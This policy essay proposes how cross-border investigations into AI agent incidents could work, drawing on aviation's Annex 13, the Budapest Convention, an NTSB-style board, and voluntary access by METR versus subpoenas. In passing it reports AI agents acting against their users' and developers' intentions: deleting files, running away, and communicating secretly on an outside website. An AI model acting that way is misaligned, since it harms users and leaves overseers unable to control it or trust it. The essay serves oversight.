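International aviation rules settle in advance who leads an investigation. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the country where an accident happens investigates, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed or built can each appoint a representative. An AI agent's failure has no obvious location. If a company in one country runs an agent on servers in a second country and the agent deletes files in a third, all three countries could claim the lead. A simple rule would give the lead to the country where most of the harm occurred and guarantee the others a place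 in the investigation.

Police can already have digital evidence preserved abroad under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States and most European countries have joined but China has not. It lets one country ask another to secure stored data quickly, for at least 60 days, while the requesting country prepares a formal request to see the data. The convention is meant for criminal investigations, and it may be hard to show that anyone committed a crime when an AI agent acted against its developer's wishes. A similar arrangement for safety inquiries would need a new agreement.

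In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not by itself give either side's investigators access to a company's logs.

In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the text sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

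### Compulsion or invitation?

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research in, and critics say this let the company set the terms. Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI allowed access to only one week of data. The agreed period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts came from its last eight days, so one week is close to what the researchers received.

The limit left out nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers later found on the abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had communicated there for weeks. Casar objects that METR also could not examine the compromise of OpenAI's own network after 13 July. An investigator with legal powers could have examined both the posts and the compromise.

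Talking to invited outsiders can be risky for employees too. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed having been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Either way, staff at any AI company may now be more careful about what they tell invited outsiders. An official investigator could summon staff as witnesses, which would give them a legal reason to answer.

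Ezell and colleagues also point out that public databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's reasoning, because reporting to them is voluntary.

Supporters of voluntary access can point to its speed and its reach across rival companies. METR published its findings two days after Alabama announced its subpoena and before California or the FTC had issued one. For its May 2026 report, METR received internal models and non-public information from four developers and documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. No law at the time gave anyone the power to demand those models and that information from all four companies.

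Compulsion can make people less candid, especially if the investigator can also punish them. Blumenthal's letter says that breaking into other firms "could be considered a federal crime". A US witness who fears prosecution can refuse to answer, and a company's lawyers will advise staff to say as little as possible. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), the legal scholars Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, forensic experts and insurers, and found similar caution after ordinary computer attacks. Lawyers often tell forensic firms not to put their findings in writing, because an opponent in court might obtain them, and this also leaves the company with less to learn from.

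This argument is strongest against what happened after July. By early November, the FTC and at least three states had served OpenAI with separate subpoenas, and most of these authorities could later sue it. If OpenAI gave any of them a frank account, that might help the others. The argument is weaker against an investigator like the NTSB, which cannot fine anyone and whose conclusions cannot be used in damages suits.

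Voluntary access also does not guarantee candour. OpenAI and Microsoft were both cooperating, but OpenAI gave METR more complete data only after a test had shown how much was missing, and Microsoft corrected its mistaken explanation after repeated questioning. Both cases were helped by an outsider who knew enough to ask again. A power to compel answers would matter most when a company declined to answer the second time.

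The NTSB's combination of subpoenas and invited participation therefore seems a better model for AI agents than either alone. Developers, deployers and hosts would supply experts, because few outsiders understand their systems, and the investigator would use subpoenas when cooperation failed. Congress or the EU would have to create such a body by law and give it three things the NTSB does not have: rules on how long companies keep agents' logs, the right to run the models involved, and the right to a response from private companies to its recommendations.

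One difficulty is deciding when a joint investigator should act. An air crash is hard to miss, but AI agents misbehave often and mostly do little damage. The 100 notices that OpenAI sent would overwhelm any investigator who had to examine each case as thoroughly as a crash. One remedy could be to follow the European classification of grid incidents, which requires an expert panel only for the highest grades. But a fixed scale can miss part of a serious failure, as the classification's 30-second threshold for high voltage shows. A board for AI agents would need a threshold above which it must investigate, and the freedom to take up smaller cases in which several companies each hold part of the record.
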